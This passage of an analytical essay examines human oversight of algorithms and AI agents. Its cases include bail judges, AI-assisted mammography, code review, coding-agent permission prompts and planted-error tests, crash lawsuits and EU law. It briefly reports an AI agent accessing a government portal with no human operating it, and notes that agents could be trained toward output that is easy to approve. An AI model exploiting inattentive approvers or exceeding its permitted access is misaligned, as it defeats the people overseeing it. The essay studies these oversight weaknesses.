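The two studies tested different things, so the judges' results need not contradict those of the hotline staff. Someone with good records can easily improve on a score calculated without them. It is much harder to predict a stranger's behavior better than a working algorithm does. Judges also saw things the algorithm could not, such as how the defendant behaved in court, but most of them would have decided better if they had given these things less weight. The track-record argument for pre-emption depends on this kind of evidence.

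A court that banned overrides would lose the good judgement of the best 10 per cent of judges. It could instead compare how well each judge's overrides perform against the algorithm, but it would need many decisions per judge to tell skill from luck.

Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. In one version of the paper, Albright finds the results consistent with recommendations protecting judges from some of the consequences of a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then reoffends, she can say that she followed the recommendation. Radiologists have a similar incentive to follow AI advice, since the mock jurors judged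 a radiologist more harshly when he had missed something the AI had found.

Elections had a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. The judges' trust in the algorithm is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the election calendar, so their reliance on it probably changed for another reason.

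People may keep following a tool after someone changes what it recommends. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examined a tool that American immigration officers used when deciding whom to detain. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention in many more cases, but officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overturn an officer's decision to release someone. Officers who judged each recommendation on its merits would have disagreed with the tool much more often after the change. But the actual officers may have taken the change as an instruction from their superiors, in which case they were complying with policy more than trusting the tool.

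### Breast screening

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University explains that in the MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported or ordinary screening.

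The trial's main question was how many cancers screening would miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counted interval cancers, which come to light between two screenings or within two years of the last one. AI-supported screening was no worse than ordinary screening by the trial's standard, which allowed a margin of 20 per cent. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that AI-supported screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for ordinary screening, and that both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Earlier results, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, showed 29 per cent more cancers detected with AI and 44 per cent less reading of mammograms, without more false alarms.

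For every 100 cancers that ordinary screening found, about 36 more were diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers. Screening with AI found 129, and about 31 more were diagnosed between screenings. It therefore found 29 more cancers, but there were only four or five fewer interval cancers, a difference that may be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would have gone unnoticed until at least the next screening. Earlier treatment may have helped some of these women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

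Still, this trial is the strongest field evidence described here that people and AI together can do better than people alone, because it was randomised and very large. It also avoided part of the difficulty the judges faced. Radiologists still had to decide how much weight to give the software's scores and marks, but the score determined how many of them would read each mammogram. If the whole reduction in readings came from dropping second readings, about 880 of every 1,000 mammograms had one reader and the other 120 had two.

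The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists contributed. It also introduced the risk scores and the marks together, so either could explain the extra cancers found.

### Reviewing code written with AI

Software companies also have to decide where to use scarce human attention. A programmer usually submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

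| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gives a stricter estimate of AI's effect, a 1.46-fold increase. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when and how heavily to use AI. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but found that the typical pull request had grown.

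Because the company had also grown, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. Those with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, and those with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers wrote more comments in total but could not keep up. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment as before. This looks more like a shortage of time than growing trust in the code.

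Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 per cent, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. They are much weaker evidence that less human review did no harm, because people can reverse only the faults they notice, and a security flaw can stay hidden for years. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may not have been catching much before.

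Findings from other projects are mixed on how carefully people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by humans working with AI received no explicit review before they were closed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average.

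Some of the disagreement depends on how researchers count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

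Skipping a review can also be sensible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that sometimes merge changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that developers saved their attention for riskier changes.

### Approving an agent's actions

Code review takes place after an agent has finished a piece of work. Many agents also stop to ask permission along the way, for example before they delete a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who answer such requests all day gradually stop examining them:

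1. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them.
2. It repeatedly asks her to approve single steps, nearly all of them routine, while she is trying to get her own work done.
3. She starts to answer quickly and by habit, and finds it hard to switch to careful thought when an unusual request appears.
4. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses some of the skill she would need to judge it.
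5. If the developer treats her approvals as a sign of success, training may reward the agent for output that is easy to approve.

They sum this up in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper presents no new data. The first three steps fit the older research on automation well, and the fourth depends on the mixed evidence about deskilling. The last is a reasonable worry, but they describe it as a potential problem and do not show that it has happened.

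Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on the second and third steps. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of its plans. So users of the same product push back much more when it asks them to judge something substantial. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all the related changes together.

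Users also change how they supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a February 2026 Anthropic study of this change. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

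Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Experienced users seem to have adapted by authorising less and watching for trouble instead, which gives the objection some support. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it. Interrupting an agent requires at least some monitoring.

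However, the increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of care than it seems. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, but users who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's text, also notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had.

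### Telling sound trust from inattention

A person who approves 97 per cent of an agent's requests may be supervising it very well or hardly at all. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and two people each reject 30. One reads carefully and rejects nine dangerous requests and 21 harmless ones. The other rejects 30 at random and will probably approve all ten dangerous ones. Their approval rates are the same, so, as with overrides, we need to know separately how often each person rejects dangerous requests and how often they reject harmless ones.

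A rising approval rate is equally ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent in their earliest reviews and 42.4 per cent in their latest, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

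Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers often comment to point out faults, so if the code had fewer faults, they would have written fewer comments even while reading just as carefully. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

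Comment length is also inconclusive. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that the median comment was only 11 words long, which leaves little room for comments to get shorter as attention fades. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is hard to interpret because most of that could be time in a queue.

Mitchell and colleagues list several kinds of data that could help:

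- The time someone spends on a request should rise with its difficulty. If a complicated plan gets the same two seconds as a simple one, she is probably not reading it.
- People who are paying attention should ask for more information when more is at stake.
- Someone can examine a sample of past approvals to find out how many were mistakes.
- An organisation can plant known errors and count how many people catch.

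Planting errors is the most direct test of whether people catch bad machine advice, because the organisation knows the right answer. Anthropic reports such a test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

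If the testers rejected ordinary requests about as often as Claude Code's users do, 3 per cent of the time, they were between four and five times as likely to reject the dangerous one, so they were paying some attention to what they approved. But nearly all of them would have let the dangerous command run, which supports the claim that approval becomes routine.

The exact figures may not apply to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have harmed them. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

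People who approve an agent's requests without reading them may have a good reason. Reading 300 requests a day at ten seconds each would take a programmer 50 minutes. If the agent almost never proposes anything dangerous and she can undo its mistakes, she may be right to spend that time on something else. But then her approval does not make the agent any safer, and her employer should not count it as a safeguard.

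Collecting better data also carries risks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that records of how people review are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge performance. Staff who know their manager counts rejections can reject a few harmless requests each day, which would improve the figures without catching more mistakes.

### What people say about checking

Companies often describe how they supervise AI by stating their rules. In the Wharton survey, almost half of the managers said that a person had to approve the AI's work first. That may well be the rule, but their answers are not evidence of how closely anyone reads the work before approving it.

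Records show that people find ways around such rules. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed its requests for permission or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with those requests switched off. A product can therefore offer human approval by default while many of its users work without it. These users are not the managers who answered the Wharton survey, so the figures do not show that any manager was mistaken.

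People who do the checking sometimes describe it less favourably. Mitchell and colleagues quote developers who find the work "stultifying" or say that they have to "babysit the outputs". Because people chose to publish these complaints, they don't show how common the experience is, but they fit the results with planted commands. A manager could truthfully say that a person approves everything the agent does, even if her staff would approve six out of seven dangerous commands.

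## Accidents, court cases and legal duties of the human overseer

When a person fails to stop a machine's mistake and someone is hurt, investigators and courts decide who is responsible. Their records describe a single failure in much more detail than a field study can. In four well-documented cases, people and companies received very different shares of the responsibility. Whether those shares were fair depends on what the person knew, what they could control, and who bore the consequences.

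### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

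- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicyclist and an unknown object. With each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path.
- It recognised 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and to give the operator time to take over.
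- When the second was up, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only soften one.
- Vasquez began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB found that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers disputed this, saying that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). On either account, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

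Vasquez therefore had some control. She also knew enough to see the danger, since Uber had trained her on the system and employed her because the system might fail. She does not perfectly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job.

But Uber had removed or neglected other safeguards that might have prevented the crash. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference, although simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the software could not predict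 that anyone would do so.

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely when it seldom fails. Complacency may explain why she felt safe looking away, but putting on a television show is a choice, unlike the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described. An employer should still expect some operators to make that choice, and Uber could have discovered it by watching a few recordings.

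The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors treated the company and the operator separately. Sheila Polk, a county attorney who took the case because the local office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that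 Vasquez had had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber took the second employee out of the car.

Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune, and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. It is hard to say whether this was fair to her without knowing why Polk cleared Uber, but the NTSB's findings suggest that the company's decisions, which affected its whole test fleet and not just her car, were at least as important as hers.

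### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention throughout. McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

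McGee had plenty of warning. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. When McGee ignored alerts to pay attention, the car gave him a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he shifted into park and back into drive. He received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that same journey.

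Even so, McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the jury that he had thought of the car as his copilot, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Tesla had encouraged such beliefs by telling viewers of a 2016 advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. McGee's belief may have been sincere, but after 23 strikeouts it was not reasonable. He may also have learned from the strikeouts that he would lose only a few seconds by ignoring a warning.

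He had more direct control than Vasquez because he was pressing the accelerator. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, this overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour on that road. The two sides disagreed about whether it also switched off the automatic emergency braking.

The plaintiffs did not deny that McGee was careless. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it could not handle and should have done more to make sure they were paying attention. They also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Stempel (2025) reported that the judge, Beth Bloom, let this last claim go to trial partly because drivers might have trouble finding information about the risks in a manual they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

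In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts total compensation at about $129 million and Tesla's share at about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

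The percentages therefore account for only part of what Tesla owes. The amount can also depend on who was killed. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most of the fatal Autopilot crashes killed the driver. In most American states, a driver who was 67 per cent responsible for his own injuries would collect nothing. Tesla could therefore owe nothing for a driver's death, even if the same fault in the same car could cost it $243 million when a bystander is killed.

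Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had argued that McGee deserved sole blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Tesla then appealed, and Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it. The states asked the court to limit any punitive damages it upheld to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million.

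The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) may be the best statement of Tesla's case on the facts. The Chamber and three other business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Restricting Autopilot to certain roads, watching drivers with a camera, and braking automatically for obstacles outside the lane were not standard at the time. Braking for obstacles outside the lane might also have made cars stop for imaginary hazards and caused other crashes. The groups warn that if adding one safety feature makes a company liable for leaving out others, companies will add fewer.

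These are reasonable objections to requiring a new kind of braking, but they are weaker against the plaintiffs' complaint about strikeouts. Tesla could already lock inattentive drivers out of Autopilot and chose to let them back in within seconds. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer wait would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative. It is uncertain, because McGee might have been just as careless without Autopilot.

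The plaintiffs answered Tesla's appeal in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the appeals court to set the verdict aside (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The plaintiffs also had trouble getting evidence. Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations. A driver accused of causing a crash would usually have little chance of recovering such data himself.

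### The nH Predict lawsuit

Vasquez and McGee each had a few seconds to act. In health insurance, people have longer to consider a machine's output, but their employers may give them reasons to follow it.

nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care, for example in a nursing home, after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with records of earlier patients. The company naviHealth, which belongs to the American insurer UnitedHealth, used it when managing care for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in a federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that patients still needed. According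 to the complaint, Lokken was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle when the payments stopped, and his family then spent about $150,000 on his care.

UnitedHealth denies this. It says the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need. The company also says that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, that physicians make any decision to refuse coverage, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

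The families and the company could both be partly right, because a physician may sign every refusal while the algorithm's estimate determines when someone asks for one. In November 2023, the medical news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm predicted, down from an earlier target of 3 per cent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average across many patients, an employee could keep one patient longer only by sending another home early.

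If STAT's report is accurate, these employees had the knowledge that human overseers often lack, because they could read the patient's records and speak to the family and the nursing home. But they were not free to act on what they learned, and that alone makes the review inadequate under Buddeberg's conditions for a human in the loop.

The complaint also alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal about 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 18 successes are little evidence about the other 9,980 refusals, and it is a mistake to call 90 per cent the error rate, as some people have. The successes are some evidence that the first human review missed obvious mistakes.

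In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. If they are, patients and their families have so far had to pay for care themselves or go without it.

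### The Post Office Horizon convictions

In 1999, the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Horizon is relevant here because managers and courts trusted the system over the people who said it was wrong, although it used no AI and the people it harmed were not assigned to oversee it.

Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, found that Horizon showed more money than they had in the till. The Post Office told them to make up the difference and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while she was pregnant.

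The sub-postmasters knew that the figures did not match their cash, and many knew they had taken nothing. They could recount the money and call a helpline, but they could not examine the software. They did not know that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely. Some signed accounts they believed were wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office then treated signing them as a crime.

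English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule. A defendant now has to point to some evidence of a fault, and in these cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it. The presumption is dangerous for a complex system that only the accuser can inspect, though it is sensible for a device that anyone can test, such as a pocket calculator.

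Each shortfall also looked like one person's dishonesty. The Post Office told some sub-postmasters that nobody else was having the same trouble, and the pattern became clear only when they found each other. The refused loan applicants were in a similar position.

In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. Some Post Office staff probably did trust the computer too much, but the organisation's conduct was worse than automation bias because it also withheld evidence of faults.

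Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. By then, sub-postmasters had lost their savings, their reputations and in some cases their freedom. The government, which owns the Post Office, has since paid more than £1 billion in compensation, so taxpayers have borne most of the financial cost. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute.

Each of these cases involved a person who could be accused. In October 2026, however, OpenAI admitted to an Australian inquiry that one of its agents had accessed a government portal. No human was operating the agent, so questions about blame have to go to the company itself.

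### What selected cases cannot show

We cannot use these cases to estimate how often human overseers fail, because they are not a random sample. We know about them because someone died, went to prison or lost a great deal of money, and because an investigator or a court made people hand over records.

Other cases are settled before a court can decide who was responsible. Just before trial, Tesla settled a well-known lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash for an undisclosed sum. Companies have more reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, so the cases that reach a verdict may make companies look less responsible than they usually are. These cases could also make companies look more responsible, since lawyers are more likely to take cases they expect to win.

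The cases also don't show whether the law generally blames the nearest human. The operator was convicted in Arizona, and the company paid most of the known damages in Florida, but the Arizona case was a criminal case against one person, while the Florida case was a civil one in which a jury could divide responsibility by percentages. If Herzberg's family had sued Uber instead of settling, a jury might have divided the responsibility much as the Florida jury did.

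Hindsight bias can also distort how we read all four cases. They can still show how a failure happens and what evidence it takes to discover it. In three of them, the company held information that the person accused or harmed needed, one of the problems that new European laws try to address.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person who oversees it must be able to:

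- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

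Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor how the system works and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers and users that break these rules face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

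The bank that gave its loan officer two minutes per application would probably break Article 26. The officer can override the software but has no training in how it works, and two minutes is hard to describe as the necessary support. The Act does not say how much time is enough, so a regulator or a court would have to decide. The Act places the duties on the bank and the developer. It does not fine the officer, which makes it harder for the bank to treat her as the only person at fault.

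Article 14 names a psychological bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a law and makes it better. Still, awareness is a weak remedy. The physicians in Pakistan had just taken a course on evaluating AI output critically, and errors in ChatGPT's recommendations still made their diagnoses worse. The Act requires effective oversight, but a provider could appear to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to its manual.

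The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European rule that already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

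European data protection authorities have said that a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee give each decision token approval. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the person affected might have no remedy, because the lender did not know how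 SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This ruling is important for human-machine teams because it is based on how much the machine's output influences the decision, whatever the formal arrangement. But it leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. A loan officer who accepts every refusal indicated by the score clearly relies on it strongly. The case is less clear for an officer who reads the files and overrides a tenth of those refusals.

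### Liability for defective software

The new EU Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for certain harm that a defect causes even if nobody was careless or otherwise blameworthy.

Several of its rules deal with problems that the four cases raise. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. In judging whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply because it could not predict what the system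 would learn. Matthias argued that this kind of unpredictability might leave nobody to blame.

The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes an injured person because someone else was careless. If the Florida crash had happened in Europe under these rules, and a court had found the same damage and a defect that helped to cause it, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole $129 million and could then have tried to recover some of it from McGee. Under the Florida verdict, it owed $43 million of that amount. But the directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages like the $200 million in the Florida verdict.

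If the emergency doctor's patient is harmed because the scan software missed his clot, the patient could likewise claim from the manufacturer, even if the doctor was also careless. He would have to show that the software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed clot would not be enough to show this, because all such software misses some.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses by themselves, so the refused loan applicants would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

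### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, since they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they override it. The policies therefore, in his view, make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong.

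The first part does not hold for all human oversight. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County made up for many of the wrong scores because they had other information about the families. But most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have, so an agency cannot assume that its staff will help.

The second part, a claim about how agencies behave, is harder to test. The nH Predict case partly fits it, because UnitedHealth's defence depends on the physicians who sign the refusals. However, a company would probably make that defence whether or not a law required human oversight.

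Defenders of the European rules can reply that human oversight is supposed to be one safeguard among several, since the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test for accuracy and keep technical records. They can also argue that people need someone who can listen to them and reverse a decision, even if that person improves accuracy only slightly. The Horizon convictions show that innocent people can be convicted when nobody with authority takes their word seriously against a computer's records.

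Both replies are good reasons to keep human oversight, but neither shows that a particular overseer makes a particular system safe. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would take time and money, and an agency could exaggerate its evidence. But if an agency planted known errors and found that its reviewers caught only one in seven, it could no longer defend the system by saying that a person checks every decision.
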